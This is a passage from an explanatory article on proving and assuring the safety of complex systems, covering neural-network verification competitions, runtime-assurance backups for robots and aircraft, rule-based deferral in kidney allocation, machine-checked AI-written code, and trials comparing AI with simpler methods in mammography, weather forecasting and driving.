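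Memory use is another obstacle to verifying neural networks. Duong et al. try to reduce memory use in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* by verifying a network in parts. On seven networks and 140 requirements, their method solved nearly seven times as many problems as the leading tools.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition, VNN-COMP, had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, came second with 3,108. These rates are high, but the organisers limit the total time for most benchmarks to about six hours, so people tend to propose problems that the tools have some chance of solving.

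The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. This difference in size overstates the progress in verification, because the requirements for the larger network are much narrower. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, each one concerns small changes to the pixels of a single photograph. An ACAS Xu requirement can cover a range of distances, angles and speeds.

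Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it loses some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, a task that ordinary networks get right well over 90% of the time. "Proved" means that the network classified the photograph correctly and the tool α,β-CROWN showed, in at most 1,000 seconds, that no change within the limit could alter the answer.

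| Largest change to each pixel | Network | Correct | Proved | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps out of 255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps out of 255 | wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

For the smaller changes, the wider network was more accurate, but the tool could prove less about it. The wider network may be just as robust, since the tool ran out of time on more of its cases. A regulator who wants proof would still have to prefer the narrower one. Protecting against changes of 8 steps, which people can barely see, reduced accuracy far more than protecting against the smaller changes did.

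Verifiers are programs too, so they can contain bugs. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. The organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different machines round differently. The organisers of the 2025 competition found inputs that broke a requirement on one machine and met it on another. Something an engineer proves about a network on a workstation may therefore not hold on the aircraft's computer. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can account for rounding in their calculations.

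### Trees, curves and boosted trees

A single decision tree is easy to verify. Each of its endpoints, or leaves, gives one prediction for a range of inputs, such as "age over 65, pulse above 130". To verify a requirement, a program only has to check the predictions of the leaves that cover inputs the requirement applies to. A tree with 128 leaves needs at most 128 checks.

An EBM without joint terms is almost as easy to check. Its lowest possible total is the starting value plus the lowest point of every curve within the allowed range. This limit is exact because each input can vary freely. Suppose the starting value is −2.0, the pulse curve adds at least 0.9 for any pulse above 130, and the other curves together subtract at most 0.7. The total is then at least −1.8, so every patient with such a pulse has a predicted risk of at least 14%. With joint terms, the program has to try combinations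 of the inputs they share, which is still quick if there are only a few.

Boosted trees are much harder to verify because each patient ends up in one leaf of every tree. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with eight leaves each has 8¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Most are impossible, because they require, for example, a patient to be both under 40 and over 65, but the verifier has to work out which. Kantchelian and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding an input that changes an ensemble's prediction is NP-hard, so in the worst case boosted trees are no easier to verify than neural networks.

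In 2019 Chen and colleagues turned the task into a graph problem. Each leaf is a point, and a line connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. When every pair in a group of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share some input. A group of mutually connected leaves, one from each tree, is therefore a combination that can occur, and the verifier looks for the one with the highest or lowest total. To save time, it can solve small groups of trees separately and add up the results. This gives a valid limit, but it may be too loose to prove the requirement.

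The amount of checking grows quickly with the number of inputs. The 1,000 trees contain at most 7,000 yes-no questions. With 3,500 questions about each of two inputs, they divide the possible patients into about 12 million cells, and a computer can check every one. With 1,400 questions about each of five inputs, there are about 5 × 10¹⁵ cells.

Some requirements are easier to build into a model than to verify afterwards. Popular boosted-tree programs can force every tree to predict a risk that never falls as a chosen input rises. A sum of such trees has the same property, so a bank could guarantee that more missed payments never improve an applicant's score, without having to search for counterexamples.

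Some classical models are harder to verify than some neural networks. A rule list or an explainable boosting machine (EBM) is easy to check, and so is a very small neural network, but a large ensemble of boosted trees can be too complex for a verifier to handle.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

Verification also requires a precise statement of what the system must do. "Two trains never occupy the same block" is precise, but "recognise a pedestrian" is not. Making it precise would mean defining which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, at any distance, in any clothing and in any light. A program that applied this definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

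Researchers therefore prove substitute properties. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a reduced version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects in an image. A verification tool has to show that after any small change to a given image, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The proof covers only small changes to that one image. If the network missed a pedestrian in the original image, there is no correct detection to verify.

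In another benchmark, a second network generates images of the road ahead with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier has to prove that the first network's estimate is close to that distance. The proof covers a continuous range of scenes instead of one photograph. But it applies only to scenes that the second network can generate, and nobody has proved that these look like real roads.

Language raises the same difficulty. A third benchmark includes a small network that detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. For each question, the benchmark takes many rewordings, converts each into a list of 30 numbers, and uses the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier has to show that the network recognises every point in the box, but a user can still phrase the question in a way that falls outside it, which the proof does not cover.

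Simple models have the same problem when the requirement is about the world, such as that NEWS2 identify the patients who are in danger. Proof is most useful when the requirement concerns what the system itself does. A car maker can't prove that a network recognises pedestrians, but it may be able to prove that a simple backup brakes whenever the radar reports an obstacle within stopping distance. That proof wouldn't show that the radar's reports are correct.

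## Can simple and complex methods be combined safely?

A car can steer with a neural network and have a simple, proven backup that brakes. The network does most of the driving, and the safety proof has to cover only the backup and the switch that triggers it. Engineers call this design runtime assurance. Readable rules can also decide the clear cases and pass the rest on, a strong model can train a smaller one to replace it, or an AI system can write ordinary software together with a proof that a computer checks.

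### A complex controller with a simple backup

Sha (2001) called the idea behind runtime assurance "using simplicity to control complexity". His Simplex architecture has a complex controller that performs well but can't be verified, a simple verified backup, and a decision module that chooses between them.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains how to combine simple and complex methods safely, using the example of two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proved correct. The system runs the fast program and checks that its output is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, change or delete any. The result is therefore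 correct whatever the fast program does.

Checking is harder for machines that move, because a computer often can't determine whether a steering command is correct. The decision module instead predicts the state the command would lead to, and allows the command only if the backup could still recover from that state.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. It has sophisticated control software and a secondary controller based on the older Boeing 747. The sophisticated software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. The unverified part can even be a person. For example, a patient with a morphine pump can press the button at any time, and the pump has to remain safe regardless.

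### Sha's reliability model

A company could also spend its money on several complex versions of a program and let them vote. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's own, compares the options with a formula:

R = e^(−kCt/E).

R is the chance that a program runs for time *t* without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and *k* is a constant. The failure rate, kC/E, rises with complexity and falls with effort. Sha bases the formula on three postulates: complexity causes bugs, the last bugs are the hardest to find, and every budget is finite.

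Suppose one complex program, with C = 1 and the whole budget of E = 1, fails on average once in ten years, so that *k* is 0.1 per year. The company can spend the same budget in other ways:

| Use of the budget | Failure rate of each part, per year | Chance of no failure in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| One complex program | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| Three complex versions that vote | 0.3 | 83.3% |
| A complex program and a backup a tenth as complex, with half the budget each | 0.2 and 0.02 | 99.6% |

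Voting needs at least two of the three versions to work. The probability of this is 3r² − 2r³, where *r* is the probability that a single version works, e^(−0.3) or about 74%. The design with a backup fails only if both parts fail.

The 99.6% assumes a perfect switch. If the switch is as complex as the backup and the three parts share the budget equally, the figure falls to 96.3%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the switch. Ancel (2022), writing about small drones, therefore requires a monitor to be simpler than the autopilot it checks, less likely to fail, and independent of it. An industry standard for drones includes this approach.

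The formula linking effort to failure rate is an assumption. If the failure rate fell only with the square root of effort, the three voting versions would reach 93.2% and beat the single program. The simple backup would still do best, at 99.8% with a perfect switch. The argument for a simple backup therefore depends less on the formula than the argument against voting does. Both calculations also assume that failures are independent, but separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

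### How early the switch must act

A verified backup doesn't help if it takes over too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, or 35 metres if the brakes take half a second to respond. If the backup takes over only when an obstacle is 30 metres away, the car with the delayed brakes will hit it, even though the backup works exactly as proved.

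Designers therefore use two limits. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a cart that moves back and forth to balance an upright rod. The outer limit marks the angles and positions beyond which the rod will fall. The complex controller may operate only inside a tighter limit, and the backup takes over between the two limits. In another example, a car must stay 0.5 metres from a wall, and the complex controller may drive only when the car is at least 0.75 metres away. The car's estimated position can be wrong by 0.25 metres, which could use up the whole gap and leave no room for the car to turn.

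*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tests how large the margin has to be for a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Jäger and colleagues calculated the positions and headings from which each of two simple backup controllers could provably recover. Twenty times a second, the decision module checked the complex controller's command by simulating the robot's motion a short way ahead. If the command would take the robot to a state from which neither backup could provably recover, a backup took over before it got there. To create an emergency, Jäger and colleagues reversed the complex controller's steering.

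They first ran 4,000 simulations with the same equations of motion as the proof. Looking 0.05 seconds ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. They then tried the real robot on circular paths, with each backup alone and with both, on three different curves:

| How far ahead the module looked | Largest distance from the path | Set-ups that broke the 1-metre limit |
|---|---|---|
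| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m | 9 of 9 |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 m | 9 of 9 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.11 m | 2 of 9 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 m | 0 of 9 |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, so a real robot keeps drifting after the backup takes over and can leave the region the proof covers. Looking further ahead fixed this, but the safe setting came from trial and error, not from the proof. Both failures at 0.5 seconds occurred in set-ups that could switch between the two backups, so the more elaborate safety system was less safe at that setting.

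Finally, Jäger and colleagues had a neural network trained to imitate a human driver control the robot, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an outdoor track, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because 0.6 seconds lies between a setting that failed on the circles and one that worked.

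### Blending commands on an F-16

A sudden switch can be unpleasant or dangerous for a pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flight tests of a system that mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here *h* is the safety margin and β sets how sharply the system reacts. To find *h*, a computer simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current position and records how close the aircraft would come to any limit. When no margin is left, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. When βh is 0.7, the pilot and the backup each contribute about half.

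In the September 2024 tests, a human pilot in a modified F-16 deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. The aircraft stayed inside its permitted airspace and above the altitude floor, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and near the floor the system stepped in earlier than necessary. The system could also supervise an AI pilot, but these flights did not test one.

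Overriding a learned controller doesn't always make it safer. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two ways to protect learned controllers that keep small drones apart when satellite positioning is poor. Both use the same worst-case estimate of the drones' positions. Overriding the controller's commands whenever the next step looked unsafe gave no measurable improvement, but feeding the estimate to the controller cut near midair collisions by 90%. The controller had learned manoeuvres that take several steps, and the overrides interrupted them. However, changing the inputs still leaves the learned controller choosing the commands, so a proof about a simple backup would no longer guarantee safety.

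### Deciding the clear cases and passing on the rest

Many medical decisions leave no time for a backup to correct them. Another option is to let readable rules decide only when the evidence is clear. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* tests this on the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in the United States were never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in a fixed priority order, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. They can depart from the order to place a hard-to-place kidney quickly, but they then pass over higher-priority patients.

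The models estimate *p*, the chance that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The study assigns a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 to taking an easy one out of it. The expected penalty is therefore 1 − *p* for keeping a kidney in the order and 0.5*p* for taking it out, so a kidney should leave the order if *p* is below 2/3.

Two readable models estimate *p*: a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each rule comes with a 99% confidence interval for *p*, based on kidneys the researchers had kept out of training. A model gives an answer only if the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. For kidneys with a very poor quality score and clear signs of damage, the tree's interval runs from 3% to 7%, so these kidneys should leave the order. For another group, the interval runs from 49% to 71%, so the tree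 abstains. The system decides when the two models agree or only one has an answer, and defers when both abstain or they contradict each other.

The researchers compared these decisions with those of XGBoost on 21,574 test kidneys:

| Group | Kidneys | Rules correct | XGBoost correct | Average cost: rules | Average cost: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agree | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
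| Only the tree answers | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the forest rules answer | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Deferred | 1,393 | – | 70.4% | – | 0.202 |

The two models agreed on four in five kidneys, and for these the rules lost almost no accuracy. Because this group is so large, it still accounts for about a third of the total loss in accuracy. The rest comes from the 3,060 kidneys for which only one model gave an answer, where the rules were 5 to 9 points less accurate. These cases were most common among kidneys of medium quality.

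These figures suggest the system defers too little. XGBoost did better on the deferred kidneys than on those a single model decided. Deferring the 3,060 as well would reduce the extra cost from 9.1% to about 3%. The rules would then decide 79% of cases instead of 93.5%, and reviewers would have three times as many cases to decide.

For 350 of the deferred kidneys, the tree and the forest rules gave opposite answers, each with a confidence interval entirely on one side of the threshold. This can happen because each interval describes a group of kidneys, and the same kidney may belong to one group that patients mostly accept and another that they mostly refuse. An interval can also mislead for a kidney that the system doesn't defer, if that kidney is unlike the rest of its group.

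The study also used XGBoost in place of human reviewers for the deferred cases, so the results don't show whether transplant staff would have done better or worse than its 70.4%. The readable system flagged fewer of the kidneys that matter most, the discarded ones with better quality scores. Of 2,738 such kidneys, it would have sent 1,920 for quick placement, compared with 2,079 for XGBoost.

In return, the staff get 113 rules they can read before the system decides anything. The researchers had an AI agent compare these rules with medical papers and guidance. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. One of the eight takes kidneys with good quality scores out of the order if the donor's blood contained a lot of creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. Recent studies suggest that these kidneys don't necessarily fail sooner, so the rule may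 reflect an outdated habit. A confidence interval can't show this, because it measures only how consistently people behaved in the past. The agent's recommendations still need clinical review.

### Training a small model to copy a large one

In distillation, a strong model, the teacher, labels the training data, and a smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. The labels are probabilities, which carry more information than a yes or no. A patient who died might be labeled with a 55% or 95% risk of death, depending on how typical the case was. After training, the hospital uses only the student.

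In *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) distilled tabular foundation models into boosted trees on 153 datasets. If a foundation model labels a row it has already been given, it repeats the answer with over 99.9% confidence, so the researchers divided each table into five parts and had the model label each part using only the other four.

| Model | Average AUROC | Time per prediction batch |
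|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (teacher) | 0.908 | 151 ms, on a graphics processor |
| XGBoost trained by TabICLv2 (student) | 0.882 | 1.9 ms, on an ordinary processor |
| CatBoost, without a teacher | 0.876 | 1.2 ms, on an ordinary processor |

Tanna and colleagues report that the student kept 96.5% of the AUROC of the best teacher on each dataset, but CatBoost without any teacher reaches about 96% by the same measure. The student kept only about a fifth of TabICLv2's lead over CatBoost. It beat CatBoost on 51% of the datasets, with an average gain of 0.021 where it won and an average loss of 0.010 where it lost. Tanna and colleagues describe CatBoost as "tuned" in the abstract, but they used the same fixed settings on every dataset, so tuning might remove the remaining difference.

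The average gain from distillation was 0.011 on tables with 21 columns or fewer and 0.001 on wider tables. Distillation can also magnify a teacher's weakness. On a table of internet advertisements with 1,558 columns, the teacher scored 0.972, below CatBoost's 0.978, and the student scored 0.950.

The student is fast but not readable. It has 300 trees, each up to six questions deep, so it can have up to 19,200 endpoints. Unlike its teacher, it doesn't need the records of past patients once it is trained.

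A hospital that wants a model it can read would need a much smaller student, such as a single short tree or an EBM, but Tanna and colleagues didn't test one. Their large students lost most of the teacher's lead, so there is little reason to expect a short tree to keep it. But a small student would avoid Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations, because the hospital would use the readable copy itself to make decisions.

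### Software that AI writes and a computer checks

An AI system can also do all its work before anyone uses the product. Someone states precisely what a program must do. The AI system writes ordinary code and a proof that the code meets the requirement, and a proof checker, a much simpler program, checks the proof line by line. Only the code goes into the aircraft or the pump. Nobody has to trust or understand the AI system, because its output is checked, as the fast program's output is in Sha's sorting example. Here, though, the check happens once, before the software runs, and covers every allowed input.

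If the AI system can't find a proof, the developers lose time, but no unproved code reaches a patient. The success rate therefore mainly affects how useful the method is, rather than how safe it is. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of precise requirements and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current rates are probably higher, but the tasks were much smaller than a train controller.

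A more recent project in mathematics suggests that proofs are becoming easier to produce. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which finished the work in 24 days and exposed errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. Behm and colleagues' 86,000-line program for the Paris metro dates from a time when people had to write such proofs largely by hand and few companies could afford them.

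Making proofs easier does not make it easier to get the requirement right. Experts already agree on the statement of a theorem, but a hospital has to write its own requirements. If a sorting program is required only to produce output in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, and the proof is trivial. Sha's example avoids this mistake by using the component that stops the fast program from deleting items.

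Two AI agents could each write the requirement from the same description, and a computer could look for cases where the versions differ. This would catch some mistakes, but not those that both agents make in the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which unclear specifications led separate programmers to make the same error, and warns that programmers with similar backgrounds tend to misread a description in the same way. Two copies of one language model have the same training, so their agreement is weak evidence that they understood the description correctly.

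People who know the workplace still have to read the requirement that a system is proved to meet. Suppose a proof shows that a pump never gives more than 0.1 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. If the ward records weight in pounds and the pump treats the number as kilograms, a 70-kilogram patient is entered as 154, and the pump may give 15.4 milligrams when the limit should be 7. The proof would still be valid, and a nurse who knows how the ward records weight would be more likely than a proof checker to find the error.

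## Where do simple methods fail, and what does choosing them cost?

Nobody can define a tumour or a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so a designer who refuses deep learning for images may have to leave the task to people or give it up. Neural networks have also outperformed classical physical models at forecasting the weather, despite the decades of work behind those models. Rules are still good at planning a car's path once another system has located the other cars, but they can be brittle, and people have to keep them up to date.

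### Rules for pixels

A rule about a single pixel in a mammogram (a breast X-ray) is useless because the same pixel may show a tumour in one woman and fat in the next, whereas the pulse column in a table of patients always holds the pulse. Before deep learning, engineers designed features by hand, such as the roundness of a bright patch or the sharpness of its edge, and fed them to a classifier. A neural network instead learns its features from examples. Its early layers usually respond to edges, and its later layers combine these into textures and shapes.

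In 2012, a neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton that learned its own features won ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best entry with hand-designed features.

Hand-designed features also did badly in breast screening. For years, American radiologists used software built on them to mark suspicious spots. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software to about 130,000 read without it. The radiologists found 85.3% of the cancers with it and 87.3% without it.

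A large randomised trial, MASAI, has since tested software with learned features within Sweden's national screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, the software highlighted suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

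The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ASCO Post adds that screening with AI found 29% more cancers, and epocrates gives the sensitivity of the control group and the specificity of both. The approximate counts below follow from these figures:

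| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and it did. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to the ASCO Post. The 12% drop in interval cancers reported in headlines is uncertain because there were so few cases. The true effect could be anything from about a third fewer to nearly a fifth more.

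The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been more dangerous by the next screening, but others might never have caused harm. Encouragingly, AusDoc reports that the AI group had 21% fewer large tumours among its interval cancers.

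MASAI tested one product in one country. In November 2026 England began a £10 million trial of AI-assisted screening that should involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). No arm of MASAI used a readable model, and no obvious candidate existed. A health service that refuses deep learning for breast screening can still screen women, but it must pay for almost twice as many readings.

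### Can an image model be readable?

In 2019 Chen, Li and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, an image network meant to be easier to follow. It compares patches of a new image with patches stored from the training images. To identify a bird, it might match the head to a stored head and the wing to a stored wing. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. On photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same design, and with some designs it was more accurate.

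A person can read ProtoPNet's sum of similarities, but a neural network computes those similarities. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that compressing an image can greatly change which patches ProtoPNet treats as alike, even when the image looks almost the same to a person. A doctor who sees two matching patches may assume the network matched them by shape when it matched them by image quality.

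In mammography, the best-known attempt starts from Mirai, a neural network that predicts whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the next five years. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* describes Mirai as largely a black box, and says that it is unclear why it performs well. In 2024 Donnelly and colleagues, including Rudin, published AsymMirai. It keeps the first part of Mirai, which turns each image into a grid of features, and replaces the rest with a simple comparison:

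1. It flips the image of one breast so that the two line up.
2. It measures how much the features differ at each place.
3. It bases the predicted risk on the places where the difference is largest.

With AsymMirai, a radiologist can see which area raised the predicted risk and examine it. On a large American dataset, its AUROC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.71. This loss of 0.05 is larger than most of the gaps on tabular clinical data, and AsymMirai still compares Mirai's features.

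To estimate long-term risk, a hospital could also use a table of risk factors instead of the image. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports that Mirai had a five-year AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the Tyrer-Cuzick model, a classical formula based on family history and similar facts. But Tyrer-Cuzick may be a weak baseline. In an earlier study, which *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* summarises, Tyrer-Cuzick scored 0.62, a logistic regression fitted to standard risk factors scored 0.67, and a neural network that read the mammograms scored 0.68. A model that used both the risk factors and the mammograms scored 0.70. The regression therefore ranked women by future risk almost as well as the mammogram network, a forerunner of Mirai, although it cannot find a tumour in an image.

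Mirai can also lose accuracy in a new setting. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* tested it on Mexican women and found a C-index of 0.63. The C-index is similar to the AUROC but accounts for when each cancer appeared. For images from one manufacturer's machines, the C-index fell to 0.55, which is close to chance, but that group was small and the uncertainty range was 0.4 to 0.7.

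*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a more recent trial that used AI risk scores to decide which women with clear mammograms should have an extra scan. Among the women the model rated as high-risk, those who had an MRI had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than those who did not. This comparison shows the value of MRI for women the model selects, but not whether a regression would have selected a group that benefits as much.

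### Weather forecasts

Classical weather forecasting uses supercomputers to solve equations for the motion of the air. These physical models are complex, but every step follows from equations that people wrote. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather.

AI models now do better at predicting hurricane tracks. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through 6 September 2026, the track forecasts from Google DeepMind's model were up to 30% more accurate at five days than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. The model only matched the official forecasts on storm strength, and its forecasts tended to jump from one run to the next. Forecasters at the Center deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because an evacuation order is hard to reverse six hours later.

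In October, Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days in advance. The European and American physical models put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. One storm is weak evidence, but DeepMind's model was also more accurate than the physical models on average that season.

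The best argument for continuing to rely on physical models is that a neural network learns from past weather and may fail outside its range, while the equations of motion hold at any temperature. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on events from 2020 that broke local records for heat, cold or wind. They compared HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physical forecast, with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The AI models generally did better across all days, but HRES did better on the record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

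This result comes partly from how the AI models were trained. Each gives a single forecast, and training to minimize squared error makes the model predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36 °C or 42 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 39 °C. If it reaches 42 °C, that forecast will look 3 °C too low, even though it was the best single forecast by that measure. A forecast that gave the probability of each outcome would have shown a 50% chance of a record.

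This doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. If a single physical run were a random pick between 36 and 42, it would also be 3 degrees too low on average on the days that reached 42. So more useful evidence comes from tests of newer AI models that produce a set of possible outcomes, as weather services do with an ensemble of physical runs.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two such models with the European centre's physical ensemble for 2022. They also included a corrected version of the ensemble. The correction fits a bell curve for each place, with a centre that is a weighted sum of the ensemble's average and a seasonal term. The second column below gives the share of record temperatures that were higher than every member of the forecast set, and the third gives the improvement in the Brier score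 for records three days ahead:

| Forecast | Records above every member | Improvement over the physical ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | 39–45% | – |
| Physical ensemble with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

The simple correction made up more than half of WeatherNext 2's lead, but it predicted records about 39% more often than they happened. The AI models' predicted frequencies were within about 6% of the real ones.

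*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year. The AI ensembles beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every forecast range, and their advantage on heat records grew as temperatures further exceeded the old record. For wind, their advantage shrank for more extreme records and longer forecast ranges.

The finding of Zhang and colleagues therefore still holds for the models they tested, but no longer for AI forecasting of record heat in general. Two of them said in Physics World (2026) that they suspected the newer models would have similar limits, but for heat, the October results are evidence against this. Both studies cover only 2022, and the ranking depends partly on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues still found the AI models ahead when they used measurements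 from 5,778 weather stations, which the AI models had not trained on directly. It is still unclear whether the AI models can forecast unprecedented rainfall or tropical cyclones.

Most AI weather models also still depend on physical models. They start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that a physical model helped to produce, and they were trained on past weather reconstructed in the same way. A weather service that switched off its physical model would need another source for both the starting estimates and the training data.

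### Driving by rules

Hand-written rules have done surprisingly well at driving, as long as someone tells them where everything is. One classic rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a car's acceleration from its speed *v* and its distance *s* to the car in front:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²).

Here *a* is the largest acceleration, v₀ the target speed and s\* the desired gap. With a = 1 metre per second squared and δ = 4, a car at half its target speed and twice the desired gap accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69 metres per second squared. When the gap shrinks to s\*, its acceleration is −0.06, so the car roughly holds its speed.

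Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, extended this rule and won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, a contest in simulated traffic built from real drives. Their planner, PDM-Closed, works as follows:

1. It finds a sequence of lanes along the route.
2. It assumes that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
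3. It generates 15 possible paths, from five target speeds and three positions across the lane.
4. It simulates each path for four seconds and scores it for safety, progress and comfort.
5. It takes the best path, or brakes hard if even that one would lead to a crash within two seconds.

The winning entry added a small neural network, but the network changed only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which doesn't affect how the simulated car moves. The contest scored that part separately for how well it matched a human driver. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and the last two rows come from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026).

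| Planner | Kind | Other cars follow their recorded paths | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN | learned | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | rules | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 92 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | – | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | rules and learned | 95.6 | 94.2 |

PlanCNN was the best learned planner in the 2023 comparison. Learned planners have since caught up with rule-based ones, but the leading planner, Mosaic, combines a learned planner with the rule-based PDM-Closed. It takes one path from each, rejects any that would cause a crash, and picks the best remaining path. If neither path passes, it brakes. This is close to runtime assurance, although nobody has proved that the check is safe. Across 1,118 scenes, the two planners each caused 25 collisions on their own, and Mosaic caused 16.

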